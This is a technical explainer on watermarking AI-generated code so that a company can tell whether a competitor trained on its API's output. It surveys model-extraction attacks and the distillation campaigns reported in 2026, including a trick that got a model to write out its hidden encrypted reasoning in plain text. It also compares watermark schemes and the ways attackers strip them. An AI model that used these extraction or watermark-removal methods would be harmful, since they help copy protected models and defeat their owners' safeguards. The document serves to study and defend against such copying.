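# Watermarking Generated Code to Detect and Deter the Copying of Code Models

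## How a code model is copied through its API, and what a watermark can show

Watermarking generated code is a way to detect that someone has trained one AI model on the output of another. A company that sells code generation uses a secret key to add a slight statistical pattern to its model's code without changing how the programs work. If a competitor trains a model on enough of that code, the new model may reproduce the pattern, and the company can test for it. Watermarks for ordinary prose mostly serve to distinguish machine-written documents from human ones. Here the company is testing a model rather than a document, so the watermark has to survive training, and a positive result suggests that the model was trained on the company's code.

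A code model is a language model that people use to write, translate, explain or repair programs. It may be a specialist or a general model that happens to be good at programming. Either way it produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text from a fixed vocabulary: a keyword such as `return`, a bracket, a run of spaces, part of a variable name. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these next-token scores into probabilities:

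$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied as it rises. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After `for i in`, a Python model may put most of its probability on `range`, but where the code needs a new variable name, the probability spreads over dozens of candidates.

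Companies that sell access to a code model usually keep its weights, the numbers set during training, on their own servers. Customers use the model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a prompt and receives an answer, and they pay by the amount of text. Most commercial APIs return the finished answer but not the full next-token scores used to generate it.

### Distillation, with and without permission

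Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In token-based distillation the student gets the teacher's written answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training adjusts the student's weights so as to make each token of the answer more probable given everything before it, which amounts to reducing

$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

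In logit-based distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full next-token scores, usually by reducing the distance between the two models' probability distributions at every position. Each token gives the student much more information this way, because the scores also show which other tokens were likely. Outsiders seldom get these scores, so copying through an API is in practice token-based.

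The teacher model's answers are samples from its distribution. A student model trained on enough of them drifts towards that distribution, including any slight bias someone has added to it. Code watermarking as a defence against copying depends on this drift.

An imitation attack is distillation without permission, in which someone trains a model on the answers from another model's API to reproduce that model's abilities. Many papers call it model extraction. AI companies routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation usually counts as an attack because it breaches the provider's terms of service. From here on, "the owner" is the party whose API may have been copied, and "the suspect model" is the model being tested for signs that it was trained on that API's answers.

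Attacks of this kind are older than commercial code models. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, a Google language model. To copy a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, they sent it 67,349 sentences from Wikipedia, for an estimated $62.35. The copy was right 91.4% of the time, against 93.1% for the original. Random strings of words worked almost as well, producing a copy that was right 90.1% of the time. Their most expensive attack cost around $500.

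Krishna and colleagues tested whether hiding an API's probabilities prevents copying. When the API returned only the winning label, the copied sentiment model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and the copies for two other tasks lost less than a percentage point each. The researchers concluded that hiding the probabilities is no real defence. This result may not hold for code, because a program is much harder to copy than a choice between two or three labels. Krishna and colleagues also tested an early API watermark, which caught careless attackers but failed against those who adapted to it.

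### The 2023 feasibility study for code

In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether the same thing could work cheaply for programming. They reasoned that few attackers could afford to build a rival to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but that many would want only one of its skills, such as translating Java into C#, which a much smaller model might be able to learn. Their target was text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's commercial models. They assumed that the attacker knew nothing about its architecture or training data and could not see its output probabilities.

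The attack begins with a public collection of programming examples. The attacker puts a fixed instruction ("Summarize the following code in one sentence") before each input and sends both to the API instead of using the human answer. Li and colleagues compared three ways of asking: the bare question, the question preceded by a few worked examples, and a two-step method that first told the model to reason step by step, then fed the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. The choice made a large difference for translation, where the better of their two copies scored 36.3 when trained on answers to bare questions and 72.2 when the questions came with examples.

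A filter then removed summaries that were too short or too long, and code in which a parser found a syntax error. Between 21% and 29% of the C# translations failed the syntax check, but so did about 17% of the human-written reference code, because the dataset consists of functions cut out of their surroundings. The authors measured the effect of filtering on the summarization task, where it shortened training by about 35% for one student and 15% for the other, and lowered performance by up to 4%. Nobody ran the code at this stage, so a watermark that keeps code syntactically valid would pass through such a filter.

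The surviving answers were used to fine-tune (train further) two public models, CodeT5-base, with 220 million parameters, and CodeBERT-base, with 125 million. Training took an average of 5 hours and 23 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips. The queries were also cheap. On the summarization task, their cost rose from 11.24 with one worked example per question to 53.29 with five. These figures are printed without a currency, but the paper's other prices are in US dollars.

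| Task | Queries | Target API | CodeT5 copy | CodeBERT copy | CodeT5 trained on the public dataset's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 2,000 | 27.51 | 24.84 | 18.61 | 11.53 |
| Translating Java to C# | 10,000 | 69.15 | 72.19 | 68.58 | 27.21 |
| Summarizing code in a sentence | 8,000 | 12.90 | 17.72 | 14.09 | 17.25 |

All the scores run from 0 to 100 and measure similarity to a human-written reference answer from a separate dataset that the attacker never used. BLEU scores summaries by counting matching sequences of words. CodeBLEU scores code by averaging four parts: two counts of matching token sequences, a comparison of syntax trees, and a comparison of how data flows between variables.

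Li and colleagues report that their copies beat the target by 10.33% on average, comparing each copy's similarity score with the API's own. The CodeT5 copy scores 9.7% below the API at writing code, 4.4% above it at translation and 37.4% above it at summarization, which averages to 10.7%, close to the published figure. By the same calculation, the CodeBERT copies score about 8% below the API. Most of the CodeT5 gain comes from summarization, where the API lost points for being wordy. One reference summary is "Patch a resource." The API's version was a full sentence about checking access, showing the context and patching the resource with updated data. A copy that has learned to be brief from the worked examples scores higher on such summaries without knowing anything more about code.

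The last column is a better measure of what the attacker gained. It shows a model with the same architecture and inputs as the copy, but trained on the public dataset's answers instead of the API's. This model scored 11.53 at writing code, less than half the copy's score. A copy trained with only 5% of the queries, about a hundred, already scored 42% higher than this model, and the benefit of further queries tapered off. For summarization, the API's answers hardly helped (17.72 against 17.25).

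None of this shows that the copied models write working programs. As the authors acknowledge, two programs that do the same thing can look different and get a low CodeBLEU score. A program that resembles the reference can also crash. The authors considered running the code to test it but left that for future work. Watermarking papers more often use pass@1, the share of programming tasks for which a single generated answer passes all the unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour).

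The study is an outdated gauge of the present danger because its target and student models are several generations old, and each student learned only one narrow task. Its procedure of collecting answers, filtering them and fine-tuning on them has aged better, as has its observation that written answers are enough to train a copy. The researchers also tried the attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much to query, and got copies that scored about 93% as high as those made from the more expensive model. They named watermarking as a defence worth developing.

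### The campaigns reported in 2026

Li and colleagues sent 20,000 main queries across their three tasks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Coding was a large part of this. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, aimed at agentic coding (where a model works through a programming job by itself, running tools as it goes) and tool use more generally. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, with coding and data analysis among several targets, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, mainly for reasoning. The exact share of code among the answers is unknown because there is no finer breakdown.

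According to the same account, some of the DeepSeek prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that it could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives a score. A student trained that way practises on its own text and gets only scores from the teacher, so a watermark in Claude's code has no obvious way to reach it. Anthropic also describes resellers who run networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An owner who marks only the answers going to suspicious accounts will therefore miss some distillation traffic and mark some answers to unrelated customers.

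The reported volumes have grown since. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had stopped sending bulk queries and were instead passing their own customers' live conversations through Claude and keeping the responses as training data. If so, the prompts in such a dataset come from real users, and their wording may not look like an attack.

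The US government has itself made the charge. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House science office memorandum of 23 April 2026, which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The abilities that the agencies list include software engineering for Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and coding for StepFun. The models allegedly copied include several built for programming, such as GPT-5 Codex and Grok Code Fast-1.

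The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. A watermark also alters responses, but it has to keep them useful because honest customers receive them too. The agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so it is realistic to assume an attacker who looks for a watermark.

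OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation aimed at protected reasoning, the internal record that a model produces while working on a task and that the customer does not normally see. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to write it out in plain text. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The operation did not target code specifically, but the reasoning is useful to someone who wants a better code model. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those given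 exact reasoning traces beat those given summaries. A watermark found only in the final program would miss a student model trained on the reasoning alone.

Anthropic has described the evidence behind its accusations in more detail than OpenAI has. Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply. When American officials accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model on distilled data,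 researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The joint advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in late September 2025.

Even solid account data, such as network addresses and payment records, can show only that a company collected answers, not that a particular model was trained on them. Anthropic had circumstantial evidence of training in the MiniMax case, where the timing of the traffic fitted the company's public product plans and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. A watermark is an attempt to get evidence of training from the suspect model itself.

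### The mark and the three parties

An API watermark is a secret statistical pattern that the owner adds to many or all of the model's answers without changing its weights. In code, the pattern often consists of substitutions meant to leave the program's behaviour the same. For example, Python programmers can write an empty list as `[]` or `list()`, and the program runs the same way unless someone has redefined `list`. Papers call such substitutions semantic-preserving transformations or, for small ones, token synonyms.

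Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unmarked models write `list()` in 10% of the places where either form would do, and that the owner's API has been writing it far more often. The owner examines 1,000 such places in code from a suspect model. If that model carries no mark, the owner should expect about 100 uses of `list()`, give or take 10 or so. A count of 160 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The p-value measures how unlikely: it is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the suspect carried no mark. The weak point is the 10% estimate, because another company's model may use `list()` more often without having been trained on the API's output.

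If the suspect model shows the pattern because it learned from marked answers, it has an inherited mark. Researchers call a watermark's ability to be inherited this way its radioactivity or learnability. With a backdoor watermark, the owner instead trains a pattern into the model's weights that shows only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. This suits an owner who fears theft of the weights. But a customer who distils the model through the API with ordinary prompts would hardly ever send the trigger, so the collected answers would seldom contain the pattern for a student model to learn.

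Three parties are involved. The verifier may be the owner or someone the owner trusts with the key, such as an outside expert. The following table lists the usual assumptions for a suspect model that outsiders can reach only through its own API.

| Party | Knows | Sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The secret key, its own model, how it marks answers | Prompts and answers passing through its API, but not what customers do with them | Which answers carry the mark, and how strongly |
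| Attacker | The API's public documentation, and perhaps that a watermark exists; not the key | The written answers; normally neither the next-token scores nor the protected reasoning | The prompts, the filtering and rewriting of answers, the other training data, and how the student is offered to the public |
| Verifier | The key, and how unmarked models usually behave | The suspect's written answers; neither its weights nor its training data | The test prompts, the number of answers, and the threshold for a positive result |

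The attacker has the most freedom. In the 2023 experiments, all of the fine-tuning data came from the target API. A company training a large model can mix marked answers with a lot of other text, reformat them or have another model rewrite them, and whether the watermark survives this has to be tested by experiment. The attacker also decides how to release the finished model. CyberScoop counts Kimi among the Chinese models released openly. Publishing a model's weights makes the verifier's job much easier, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, ask it as many questions as the test needs and read its next-token scores. If the model is available only through an API, its operator can limit questions, clean up the code before returning it or refuse the verifier as a customer. The verifier cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

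### Evidence after the fact

A watermark does not prevent a customer from collecting a code model's outputs and immediately training on them, because the marked programs are still useful. Account-level defences, such as the detection and enforcement outlined in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, are meant to interrupt the collection. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so a watermark test would have had nothing to examine. The owner can run such a test only once the student model is available to outsiders. By then the copying is complete, and the owner's remaining options are commercial, legal or political.

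The owner must also decide early whose answers to mark, because answers sent out unmarked cannot support a later test. The owner rarely knows in advance which customer will copy the model. Marking every answer avoids having to guess, but it spreads any loss of quality over all customers and releases a large amount of marked code.

That last effect limits what a positive result can mean. Customers publish the programs they generate, and other companies collect public code for training, so a model could pick up a mark even if its makers never opened an account with the owner. Its makers could also have bought the answers from a reseller. A watermark test can therefore support, at most, the claim that a suspect model learned from enough marked text to leave a trace. Determining who collected the text, and whether they broke an agreement in doing so, requires account records. A negative result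 is even weaker evidence, because a student model can learn a good deal from marked answers and still lose the mark.

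## Why watermarks made for prose leave a weaker trace in code

Before a student model can inherit a watermark, the owner has to put one into the original model's answers. Researchers first developed watermarks for ordinary prose, either by swapping words in the finished text or by biasing the model's choice of tokens as it writes. Both methods depend on places where more than one wording works, and a program has far fewer of those than a news article.

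### Swapping words in the finished text

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme designed to catch imitation of APIs that translate text, summarize it or caption pictures. The API's owner lists some common adjectives and groups each with a few rare synonyms. The owner then picks one word from each group using a secret hash function, which turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. If the word picked from the group containing "great" is "outstanding", the API writes "outstanding" wherever the model had written "great".

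To test a suspect model, the owner gives it some text to translate, counts the words that belong to any of the groups ($n$), and counts how many of them are the chosen word ($k$). With $M$ synonyms per adjective, He and colleagues assume that an innocent model hits the chosen word with probability $p = 1/(M+1)$. The chance that it does so at least $k$ times is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

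Their p-value is twice this figure, to allow for unusually low counts as well. In the main translation experiment, with two synonyms per adjective, the copy used the chosen word 92% of the time instead of the expected 33%. The p-value was below $10^{-8}$ after only 200 test sentences, and the watermark lowered translation quality by 0.2 points on a score of 30.3. The test still worked when only 10% of the copy's training translations came from the watermarked API and people had written the rest.

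These p-values are probably too small. Writers much prefer "great" to "outstanding", so the one-in-three baseline holds only as an average over a long list of words. The formula also treats every repetition of a word as an independent choice. An attacker can counter the scheme simply by replacing synonyms at random before training, as Zhao, Wang and Li (2023) point out in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*.

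Swapping words also introduces errors. One of the copied summarizers produced the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability". A reader can still understand this, but a comparable error in a program may stop it from running. Code also has interchangeable parts, but finding them takes knowledge of the programming language rather than a thesaurus.

### Biasing the choice of tokens

The method that most later work builds on comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It changes the model's next-token scores just before the software draws a token:

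1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, $\delta$, to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

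The split changes from one token to the next, so no word is green everywhere. Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the model. If $G$ of the $n$ tokens in a text are green, the detection score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the number expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call a text marked when $z$ is above 4, which should happen by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. In their tests on news-style prose, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, more than the roughly 128 needed to reach the threshold. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages.

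The formula counts each token as separate evidence. But a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so a text that keeps repeating a green pair can look watermarked when it is not. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each pair only once. Code repeats many pairs, so the verifier has fewer tokens to count than the file's length suggests.

### What the bias does to a near-certain token

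Adding $\delta$ to a token's score multiplies its odds by $e^\delta$. If the green tokens together had probability $p$ before the change, their probability afterwards is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{e^\delta p}{e^\delta p + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in a text, one green and one red, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$. Then $e^\delta$ is about 7.39. If the model has no preference between the two, the green token's probability rises from 0.5 to $7.39/8.39 = 0.881$. In a text made up of $n$ choices like this, the expected score is

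$$z = \frac{0.881n - 0.5n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.762\sqrt{n},$$

which reaches 4 after about 28 tokens.

Now suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Each is equally likely to be green. When the 99% token is green, its probability rises to 0.9986. When the 1% token is green, its probability rises to 0.0695. The model therefore picks the green token with an average probability of 0.534, so the expected score is only $0.068\sqrt{n}$, and it takes about 3,450 tokens to reach 4.

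The bias also damages the program. The marked model picks the 1% token 6.95% of the time when it is green and 0.14% of the time when it is red. The average is 3.5%, three and a half times the unmarked model's rate. In prose the less likely token is often an acceptable word, but in code it may be the wrong operator, and the owner gets almost no evidence from biasing the choice at such points.

A real green list does even worse than this example, because a random split puts both tokens on the same side half the time, and then the bias has no effect. That halves the average excess of green tokens and quadruples the text needed, to about 110 tokens for even choices and 13,800 for near-certain ones.

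Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is the usual measure of how much choice a model has. It is 0.69 for the even choice, 0.056 for the 99-to-1 choice and zero when only one token is possible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues foresaw the difficulty with code. One of their two examples of low-entropy text is a loop that sums an array, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, whose first few tokens largely determine the rest.

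Programs in the standard tests are also short. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) report in *Who Wrote this Code?* that the human-written solutions in three common Python benchmarks average 57 tokens. A function of that length might have 10 even choices and 47 near-certain ones. If the list always separates the two candidates, the function's expected score is 1.4, well below 4. Counting only the 10 even choices would raise the score to 2.4, because the other 47 tokens add more noise than evidence.

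*SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) compares prose and code directly, using one general-purpose model, LLaMA-3-8B, with the settings of the example above and thresholds meant to give 1% false positives. The detector caught 81% of marked web text and 72% of marked news text, but only 13.4% of marked programs written for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and 21.1% of those for MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks. Even these figures exaggerate the watermark's effect, because unmarked programs from the same model crossed the thresholds 8.5% of the time on HumanEval and 13.6% on MBPP. Watermarking also lowered pass@1 from 34.1% to 27.4% on HumanEval and from 56.3% to 51.9% on MBPP.

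Gu and colleagues tried to remove the wasted splits. Their method sorts the most probable tokens, pairs neighbours and makes one token of each pair green. For LLaMA-3-8B, this raised detection on MBPP from 21.1% to 85.5%, but on HumanEval only from 13.4% to 14.0%. The verifier has to run the model to rebuild the pairs, and detection on HumanEval fell to 6.7% without the original prompt.

### An early scheme aimed at copied models

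Zhao and colleagues also biased token probabilities, but specifically to detect distillation. Their scheme, GINSEW, splits the vocabulary once into two equal groups. A secret hash turns the second token of each input into a number between 0 and 1, and the first group's probability varies with that number as a cosine wave of secret frequency. A student model trained on the answers faintly reproduces the wave. The verifier sends the suspect model many inputs and looks for a peak at the secret frequency.

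The main version of the test uses the suspect model's token probabilities, and another uses only its text. On translation and story endings, GINSEW scored 19 to 29 points higher than earlier schemes when attackers tried to remove the watermark. The 100-point scale measures how well a test ranks copied models above those that weren't copied.

Programs would be a harder case for GINSEW than for a green list. If $Q$ is the first group's original probability and $c$ is the height of the wave, between $-1$ and $1$, the new probability is

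$$\tilde{Q} = \frac{Q + \varepsilon(1 + c)}{1 + 2\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The formula adds to the group's probability instead of multiplying its odds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a group whose only plausible token has a 1% chance can rise to 17.5%, compared with 7% under the green list in the earlier example. Near-certain tokens therefore get less protection.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

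Lee and colleagues proposed SWEET, the first fix designed for code. It computes the entropy before each token and applies the green-list bias only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropy and ignores tokens whose entropy is below the threshold. They tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open code model, and tuned each watermark to give the best detection for a loss of roughly a tenth of pass@1. The detection rates below allow up to 5% of human-written programs to be flagged by mistake.

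| Benchmark | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, green list | Detected, green list | Pass@1, SWEET | Detected, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET is clearly better here, although it still misses most of the data-science programs. Its advantage was less consistent in other languages. With a similar loss of code quality, SWEET detected 81.7% of C++ programs, compared with 60.4% for the plain green list, but it detected 45.7% of Java programs, compared with 51.8% for the plain green list.

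Detection with this method is more demanding because the verifier must recompute the entropy, which requires the model that wrote the code and, ideally, the prompt. Generic prompts gave worse results than the real ones but better results than the plain green list. A smaller model can replace the original with little loss, at least when both come from the same family. Lee and colleagues showed this by watermarking code with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and testing it with the 7-billion-parameter version.

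Later results for SWEET are mixed. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on MBPP, Gu and colleagues found that SWEET raised detection from 37.8% to 53.7% and reduced pass@1 less than the plain green list did. With LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval, SWEET's detection rate was 7.9%, slightly below the false positive rate on unmarked programs.

### Leaving the syntax alone

A model may be uncertain about a token that changes what the program does. For example, it may well be unsure whether the next line should begin with `if`, `for` or `return`. Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, sorted Python tokens by type and found that keywords had the highest average entropy. They also found that 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected on one benchmark were syntax, mostly brackets, punctuation and spacing.

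STONE first draws a token in the normal way. If the token is a keyword, type name, operator, delimiter or whitespace, STONE applies no bias. Otherwise, it adds the green-list bias and draws again. The detector counts only non-syntax tokens and does not need the model, so it checked one benchmark in 13 seconds, compared with 101 for SWEET. But the rule does not fully protect syntax, because the second draw covers the whole vocabulary and can still produce a green keyword or bracket.

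On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 57.1% of tasks with STONE, 50.2% with SWEET and 49.9% with the plain green list. The rates on HumanEval+ were much closer, at 58.7%, 57.4% and 57.3%. These comparisons do not include an unmarked model, so they do not show how much STONE lowers pass@1. Kim and colleagues measure detection as the chance that a marked program scores higher than a human-written one, where guessing would give 0.5. STONE reached 0.982 on MBPP+ and 0.777 on HumanEval+, compared with 0.867 and 0.710 for SWEET.

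Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about STONE. They varied the strength of seven watermarks and measured how well each combined detection with pass@1. STONE scored below the plain green list in all twelve Python comparisons. Its scores all fell between 0.666 and 0.686 across models and benchmarks, which is uniform enough to suggest a problem in the reproduction. Yu and colleagues were also promoting a competing scheme, which came first in every comparison. It biases only tokens that the grammar allows next, with twice the bias on names and values.

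Their entropy measurements qualify STONE's premise but don't contradict it. On average, syntax tokens had lower entropy than names and values. Keywords can be hard to predict, but brackets and spacing are far more predictable and lower the average.

Yu and colleagues also show that SWEET's advantage over the plain green list depends on how the software picks tokens. With random sampling, SWEET did better in five of six Python comparisons. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable, it did worse in all six. An owner therefore has to test a watermark with the decoding settings that the model's API uses.

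### Learning where to put the mark

Fixed rules about entropy or token type are crude, and two related projects train a model to find better places for the watermark. *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Guo and Cheng, 2025) uses syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together, to identify components that have substitutes. The system learns from these trees where to bias the model's choices, and it divides tokens between the green and red lists according to their meaning in context. The abstract describes the gain in detection as significant and the effect on working code as negligible, but gives no figures for either. The code page *Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (TimeLovercc) lists a training step and an entropy threshold for detection, which suggests that the verifier also has to run a model.

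*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeTracer, which pairs the code model with a small watermark model. For each token, the watermark model reads a short stretch of the preceding text and determines whether to apply a bias and which tokens go on the green list. It learns by trial and error, with one reward for programs that pass all their tests and others for a detectable mark, while the code model stays unchanged. The verifier needs only the watermark model, not the code model or the prompt, so an owner could let an outside expert run the test without handing over the code model.

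### Rewriting code to add a watermark

An owner could also let the model write normally and then have a second model rewrite the answer with a watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tested this on 1,138 Python programs from HumanEval and MBPP. Gumbel-max, the watermark that worked best in their tests, uses the key to generate a random number for each possible token rather than to choose a green list. It then picks the token with the best combination of random number and probability.

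The table gives their results for four sizes of Llama model at two temperatures. "Detected" is the share of working programs that the detector caught at a threshold meant to limit false positives to one in a thousand unmarked programs.

| Rewriting model | Still works, temperature 1.0 | Detected | Still works, temperature 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 3B | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
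| Llama 8B | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama 70B | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

No setting kept nearly all the programs working and also made the mark easy to find. The largest model's token probabilities were so concentrated that even a high temperature left almost no trace. In one successful example, the 8B model mainly changed variable names, such as `verdict` to `result` and `divisor` to `i`, which lowered the p-value from 0.12 to 0.0033. Much of SWEET's mark is also in variable names. Renaming every variable cut its detection score to about 0.8, on the same scale as STONE's.

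Rewriting is an especially hard case because the model is given a finished program and can copy most of its tokens. Even so, the effect of model size should worry an owner whose commercial model is larger and more certain than any in these experiments. Fernandez and colleagues also show that broken code can make a watermark seem easier to detect than it is in working code. At temperature 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all the 1B model's programs but only 29% of those that worked, because failed programs often contained repeated text that inflated the score.

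### Marked files and copied models

SWEET, STONE and the rewriting study all test whether a particular model wrote a particular file. Testing a suspect model for imitation changes what counts as a good watermark.

The owner has more text to work with because a suspect model will usually produce as many programs as the owner can pay for, while a single file ends after a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. At 57 tokens each, about 60 short functions provide 3,450 tokens. The owner also writes the test prompts, so SWEET's need for the original prompt is less of a problem than with a file found on the internet.

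However, a copy may learn only part of the bias, and the amount of code needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the fraction learned. If the student reproduces a fifth of the teacher's excess of green tokens, the verifier needs 25 times as much code. The verifier also has to compare the suspected copy's output with that of other models that never saw the marked answers, rather than with human-written code. Gu and colleagues' detector flagged 8.5% of unmarked LLaMA programs, so a threshold based on human code is unsafe for this purpose.

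A watermark that is easy to detect in a file may not pass to a student model at all. WaterMax, one of the schemes in the rewriting study, generates several unmarked drafts of each passage and keeps the one that scores highest. The chosen text carries a mark, but Fernandez et al. note that WaterMax cannot be used to detect whether a model was trained on that text. A green list does bias individual tokens, but the bias depends on the previous token, so a student has to learn a different set of small preferences for each previous token. Zhao et al. and He et al. tested copied models, but only on natural language, while the main SWEET and STONE experiments score code taken directly from the marked model.

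## Marking the API's answers with interchangeable pieces of code

Biasing a code model's choice of tokens achieves little where the model is nearly certain what comes next. The owner can instead let the model write its code as usual and then swap some pieces for others that do the same thing. Suppose a model writes an empty list as `[]` 99 times out of 100 and as `list()` once. The green-list bias from the earlier example would raise the share of `list()` to 7% at most, but a short program that edits the finished code can raise it to 100%. This program works without the model's next-token scores. It also cannot pick a wrong operator by chance, because the owner decides in advance which substitutions it may make. The edited code is sure to behave the same only if those substitutions are equivalent, and many published ones are not.

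### How ToSyn marks an answer

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Large Language Model-Based Code Generation APIs via Watermarks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToSyn, the first watermark designed to detect remote imitation of a code-generation API. First author Zongjie Li also worked on the 2023 feasibility study of copying code models, and mentioned plans to commercialize the watermark in September 2023.

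ToSyn applies the idea of synonyms to programming languages. It marks an answer in four steps:

1. The unmodified model writes an answer to the customer's prompt.
2. An editing program looks through the answer for places where the language offers an equivalent form.
3. At those places, it makes substitutions from a secret list that the owner has fixed beforehand.
4. The API returns the edited answer, and the customer never sees the original.

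Li and colleagues designed six schemes, each based on a different kind of synonym, and turned them into more than 30 passes, or separate rewriting steps. They define the watermark as the change in how often each synonym appears. If the unmarked model uses the chosen form in a share $q$ of the places where either form would do, and the program converts a share $r$ of the remaining places, the chosen form's new share is

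$$q' = q + (1 - q)\,r.$$

With $q = 0.14$, converting half of the remaining places gives 57%, and converting all of them gives 100%. *CodeGenGuard* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToSyn as converting every place, and its reimplementation of ToSyn, used for comparison with its own watermark, does the same. Converting every place gives a student model the clearest possible pattern to learn, but it also makes the watermark easier to notice, because a customer who reads enough answers will see that `[]` never appears.

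The original tests, like the feasibility study, used models fine-tuned from CodeT5 and CodeBERT. Li and colleagues report that the marks do not hinder normal users, add negligible overhead and allow an effective statistical test of a suspect API. They also report that attackers who know all six schemes can hardly remove the marks without badly damaging the copied model. However, Yang and colleagues later removed ToSyn's mark with further training.

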